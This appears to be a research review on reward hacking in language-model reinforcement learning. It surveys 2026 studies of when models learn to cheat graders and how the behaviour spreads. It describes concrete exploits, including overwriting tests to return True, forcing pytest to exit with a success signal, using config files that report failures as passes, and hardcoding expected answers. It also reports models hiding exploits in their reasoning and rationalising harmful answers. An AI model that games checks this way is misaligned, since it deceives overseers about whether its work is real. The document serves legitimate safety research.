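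In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied the same loophole and one other in 325 training runs, with more than 19 million rollouts in total. They used Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and varied the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per problem and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They define the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheat.

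The starting rate of cheating didn't determine the onset. A model that cheated more before training could take much longer to reach the halfway mark than one that cheated less. Prime Intellect's earlier post, *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), argued that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on badly specified rewards. Deng and colleagues credit the post with showing that the starting rate gives some information about the onset, and their own results don't rule that out.

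With more rollouts per problem, the model began using the exploit at an earlier training step, as expected from the sampling arithmetic. But a step with 64 rollouts per problem uses four times as many rollouts as a step with 16, so this doesn't show that the model needed fewer rollouts in total to learn the exploit.

The learning rate may matter even more. Deng and colleagues tried two ways of predicting the onset of hacking. Both were exactly right for the runs with less than half the usual learning rate, probably because hacking never became dominant in those runs and the paper therefore counted the last step as the onset. If so, the same model with the same loophole can finish training either mostly cheating or mostly not, depending on the learning rate.

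The onset also depended on the order of the problems, and came relatively early when the easy ones were first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit. They used a simulation of training to choose four other orders, which in real runs delayed the onset by an average of 97% compared with four standard orders. The onset also varied by chance between runs with identical settings. Using the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more gave an average error of 24%.

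The onset of reward hacking also depends on the kind of flaw in the grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced six kinds of hacking by planting biases in the grader. The onset times varied substantially, and the paper links the differences to how closely each bias was tied to the task.

Even when an exploit is available on every task, a model may not learn it during training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine several numbers, each used once, to reach a target. The model returns one file with its answer and another with the test, so it can alter either one. Of eight models trained directly with GRPO, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle.

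Each run had about 160,000 rollouts, from 5 passes over 4,000 puzzles with 8 rollouts per puzzle. An exploit with a starting probability of one in 10,000 would have appeared about 16 times. The six models may have missed the exploit because it was too rare. Or they may have sampled it a few times, but because they could also earn full reward honestly, it might have had no advantage over other successful rollouts.

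### Exploits learned from a few bad examples

Then, before starting reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, passed because o4-mini had cheated, sometimes by making the test always return "True".

After the fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but most learned the exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had been honest when trained without the fine-tuning, cheated in over 96% of cases in the final evaluation. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

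If a fine-tuned model produced exploits at the same 1.2% rate as the examples, a training step of 256 rollouts would contain about three. A small test could miss exploits that rare, but there would be enough of them for training to amplify. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the bad examples and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero, and the model did better at the real task than under any of the other countermeasures they tried.

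They also varied the share of bad examples in a smaller set of 2,000. The table gives the approximate cheating rate each model reached in reinforcement learning.

| Model | 5% bad examples | 10% or 20% bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20% after seeing about 190 bad examples among 15,600, but reached 80% after seeing 100 among 2,000. The model also got different amounts of fine-tuning in the two cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the share.

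Fine-tuning on mostly honest examples may also have made one exploit harder to find. When Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning alone, it cheated in about 60% of cases. When they first fine-tuned it on the set with 5% bad examples, it cheated in 19%.

The kind of cheating also depended on whether the model had been given the bad examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been given them, rewrote the test in almost all of its exploits. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not, never changed the test and instead changed the target number to one it could reach.

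Some of the cheating the models learned carried over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, showing them up to three tests for each problem and hiding the rest. Another language model classified each solution as cheating or not. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share classified as cheating rose after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

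These increases combine the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's results better indicate how much reinforcement learning contributed, since its rate was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after the reinforcement learning that followed. On harder problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, all three models finished between 10% and 14%.

The models had learned to overwrite the test on the arithmetic puzzle, but on HumanEval they mostly wrote the visible answers into their programs. Rewarding one exploit can therefore make a different exploit more common on another task, so an exploit's probability in the base model may be a poor predictor of its probability after training on other tasks.

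### Exploits learned from prompts and documents

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading about an exploit is enough for a model to use it. Their grader used pytest, a common testing program for Python, and had three known weaknesses. A submission could shut pytest down with a success signal before any test failed, or return an object that counts as equal to every expected answer. It could also include a settings file that makes pytest report failures as passes, much like the exploit OpenAI published. The programming problems were hard enough that the four models rarely solved them honestly.

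When the prompt described all three tricks, reinforcement learning made cheating common in all four models. Some prompts also forbade cheating, and one of them added that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat. These prohibitions delayed cheating and reduced it modestly.

In the other version, the prompt didn't mention cheating. Before reinforcement learning, the models trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents that described the tricks and labeled them misaligned, and then on ordinary instruction data from which Hu and colleagues had filtered out any text that mentioned the tricks. All four models still learned to cheat, evidently using what the documents had taught them, though Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did so later and less often.

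Of these experiments, the comparison without documents comes closest to Montezuma's Revenge. Models trained by reinforcement learning with neither documents nor hints rarely passed the grader, even though it had exploitable weaknesses. Honest solutions were rare, so a working exploit would have stood out in almost any group of samples. The same exploits would have worked on every task, but training apparently sampled them too rarely to learn from them. The base models had almost certainly read ordinary pytest documentation, so being able to assemble an exploit from known parts was not enough for them to learn to use one.

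In the December 2025 benchmark, by contrast, Qwen3-4B found its exploit unaided. The prompt gave the name of the function that would run the tests, and the model only had to define a function with that name. A prompt can therefore make an exploit much easier to find without describing any way to cheat.

Llama 3.1 8B didn't learn to cheat on the arithmetic puzzle, even after fine-tuning on bad examples, but it did learn to cheat on Hu and colleagues' problems. The availability of honest reward may explain the difference, as it did for Phi-4-mini. If so, a model's resistance to an exploit in one environment is weak evidence about how it will behave in another.

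Models can also pick up exploits from each other without any change to their weights. Hu and colleagues showed various models ten programs that had passed the grader, all written for other tasks by a cheating Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 85% of its own submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Agents that communicate during training, as in OpenAI's 2026 incident, could pass on exploits this way.

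### Training a model not to cheat

Earlier training might also make exploits rarer. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They used *character training* to teach the model a written set of principles, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then trained the resulting models in programming environments that rewarded cheating, and measured the effect on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task so that a model can pass only by cheating.

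Reinforcement learning raised the original model's rate of cheating from 3% to 38% on one part of the benchmark. The character-trained models also learned to cheat. Using about a quarter of the training to keep rewarding them for following their principles did not lower their rate of cheating. Character training did have some lasting effect on short text tasks unlike the training environments, where these models cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same reinforcement learning.

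One possible reason is that character training had not made cheating rarer in this kind of work. On the software-engineering part of ImpossibleBench, the character-trained models cheated about as often as the original model even before the training that rewarded cheating. They cheated less only on the short text tasks. Exploration depends on how often a model initially cheats in the training environment, and good behaviour in conversation doesn't guarantee a low rate there.

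A second experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models started lower and had reached 60% by then, but after 120 steps they were about level with the original. A lower starting rate delayed the behaviour but didn't prevent it, as the theory predicts. However, the rule against causing harm doesn't seem to explain the delay, because a model trained on only the other principles was about as slow.

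By the end of training, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers came after reasoning that their rules did not apply. In one case, the model reasoned that a shiv was only a small weapon. Byrnes had suggested that an agent might deliberately avoid rewards that conflict with what it wants. These models had learned principles that should have led them to avoid such rewards, but they found ways around the principles. This is limited evidence against Byrnes's idea, because it comes from one model of moderate size and because his agent also understands how training will change it.

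### Accidental and deliberate exploits

A model may plan an exploit deliberately to fool the grader, or it may stumble on one. The research group EleutherAI studied this in 2026 by tracking gpt-oss-20b as it trained on programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The first checkpoint, a copy of the model saved very early in training, used an exploit in about 3 of 10,000 attempts. EleutherAI then took the reasoning that preceded the model's successful exploits and searched it for words such as "cheat" or "bypass".

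| Checkpoint | Rate of exploits | Exploits examined | Share with no such words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 4 | 75% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 56 | 62.5% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 192 | 16.7% |

Most of the early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce a program that fooled the grader. Later ones usually looked deliberate. The first row covers only four exploits, but the other two rows show a clear change.

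The experiment provides little direct evidence about reinforcement learning, because EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples of exploits, and included a hint with every problem about how to exploit it. The rising rate therefore reflects imitation, and the starting rate would probably have been lower without the hints. The result is still relevant to how a first successful exploit might occur. Reinforcement learning rewards an accidental exploit as much as a planned one, so training can reinforce cheating even if the model has never thought about the grader.

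Individual exploits in *Countdown-Code* show the same contrast. When asked to make 57 from four numbers, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct tried several sums and failed. It then suggested that the problem might contain an error and changed the target to 175, which it could reach. This reads as a confused attempt to finish the task. Given the same puzzle, the model that had seen o4-mini's bad examples wrote that it could override the test to guarantee a pass.

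An exploit may be deliberate even when there are no suspicious words. When Hu and colleagues had models learn the tricks from documents, the reasoning concealed the exploit in nearly 100% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's entire program was usually the single command that shuts pytest down, which is hard to write by accident. Some of EleutherAI's apparently accidental exploits may also have been deliberate, although most of the early ones came before the model had learned to cheat regularly.

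A model may also learn what a faulty grader will accept before it starts exploiting the grader. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) questioned models about this throughout training. Their scores on these questions rose about 40 steps before the rate of hacking did. Higher scores predicted more hacking later, even among checkpoints that still rarely hacked. The first exploits could still have been accidental, because a few lucky successes could teach a model what the grader accepts well before it hacks often.

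Accidental exploits are the closer match to the Atari case. The agents in Montezuma's Revenge also reached the first key by luck, and their later progress depended on whether the learning algorithm could build on that success. A language model that starts to reason about the grader has a further advantage because it can deliberately look for an exploit in later rollouts.

### Whether exploits spread between tasks

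The earlier argument about exploits that work on every prompt relied on the assumption that a success on one task makes the exploit more likely on others. The speed of learning in the run_tests() experiments suggests that this assumption is correct. Deng and colleagues' version has 992 problems and uses 16 per step, so one pass takes 62 steps. If an exploit has a 0.09% chance of appearing in each rollout, it has about a 1.4% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts at a problem, and would appear on only about 14 problems in a whole pass.

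Yet in the December 2025 benchmark, exploits outnumbered correct solutions by step 80 to 100. If this benchmark had about as many problems, the model had seen each one only once or twice by then. It could not have discovered the exploit separately on most of them, so it must have learned the exploit on some problems and applied it to others.

Deng and colleagues also estimated this spread directly. Their simulation tracks the probability of cheating on each problem and includes the effect of reinforcing an exploit on one problem on its probability on the others. They fitted the simulation, including this effect, to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under eight settings. The average error in the median onset was 11%. This accuracy supports the idea that exploits spread, but a comparison with a simulation that left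 out the links between problems would be a stronger test.

Their second loophole allows a more direct comparison of general and specific behaviour. The grader accepted any program that passed the few examples shown in the prompt. A model could pass by writing a faulty solution that happened to get those examples right, or by copying the expected answers into the program. One program with copied answers returned 580,986 for a particular five-by-five grid and 0 for any input it had no stored answer for. At first, faulty solutions were much more common than clear cases of copied answers, but copying answers eventually dominated training.

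The argument predicts this, since copying answers works on every problem, while a faulty solution to one problem is useless on the next. Another possible explanation is that copying almost always passes the examples, while a quick attempt at a solution often fails, so training would favour copying even without transfer between problems. Both effects probably contribute.

Models didn't learn to use an exploit they tried too rarely, even when it was available on every task. Hu and colleagues' models, trained without hints or documents, had three exploits available on every problem and hardly ever used any of them. The six models that didn't adopt the exploit in *Countdown-Code* may be similar cases, though their honest solutions may have kept the exploit from becoming more common.

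It is also uncertain how much this favors exploits over honest solutions, because honest skills spread between tasks too. Those six models got better at an arithmetic puzzle whose numbers changed every time, so they must have learned something general. All the programming experiments with reinforcement learning left the loophole open on every training task, so the direct test suggested earlier has still not been done.
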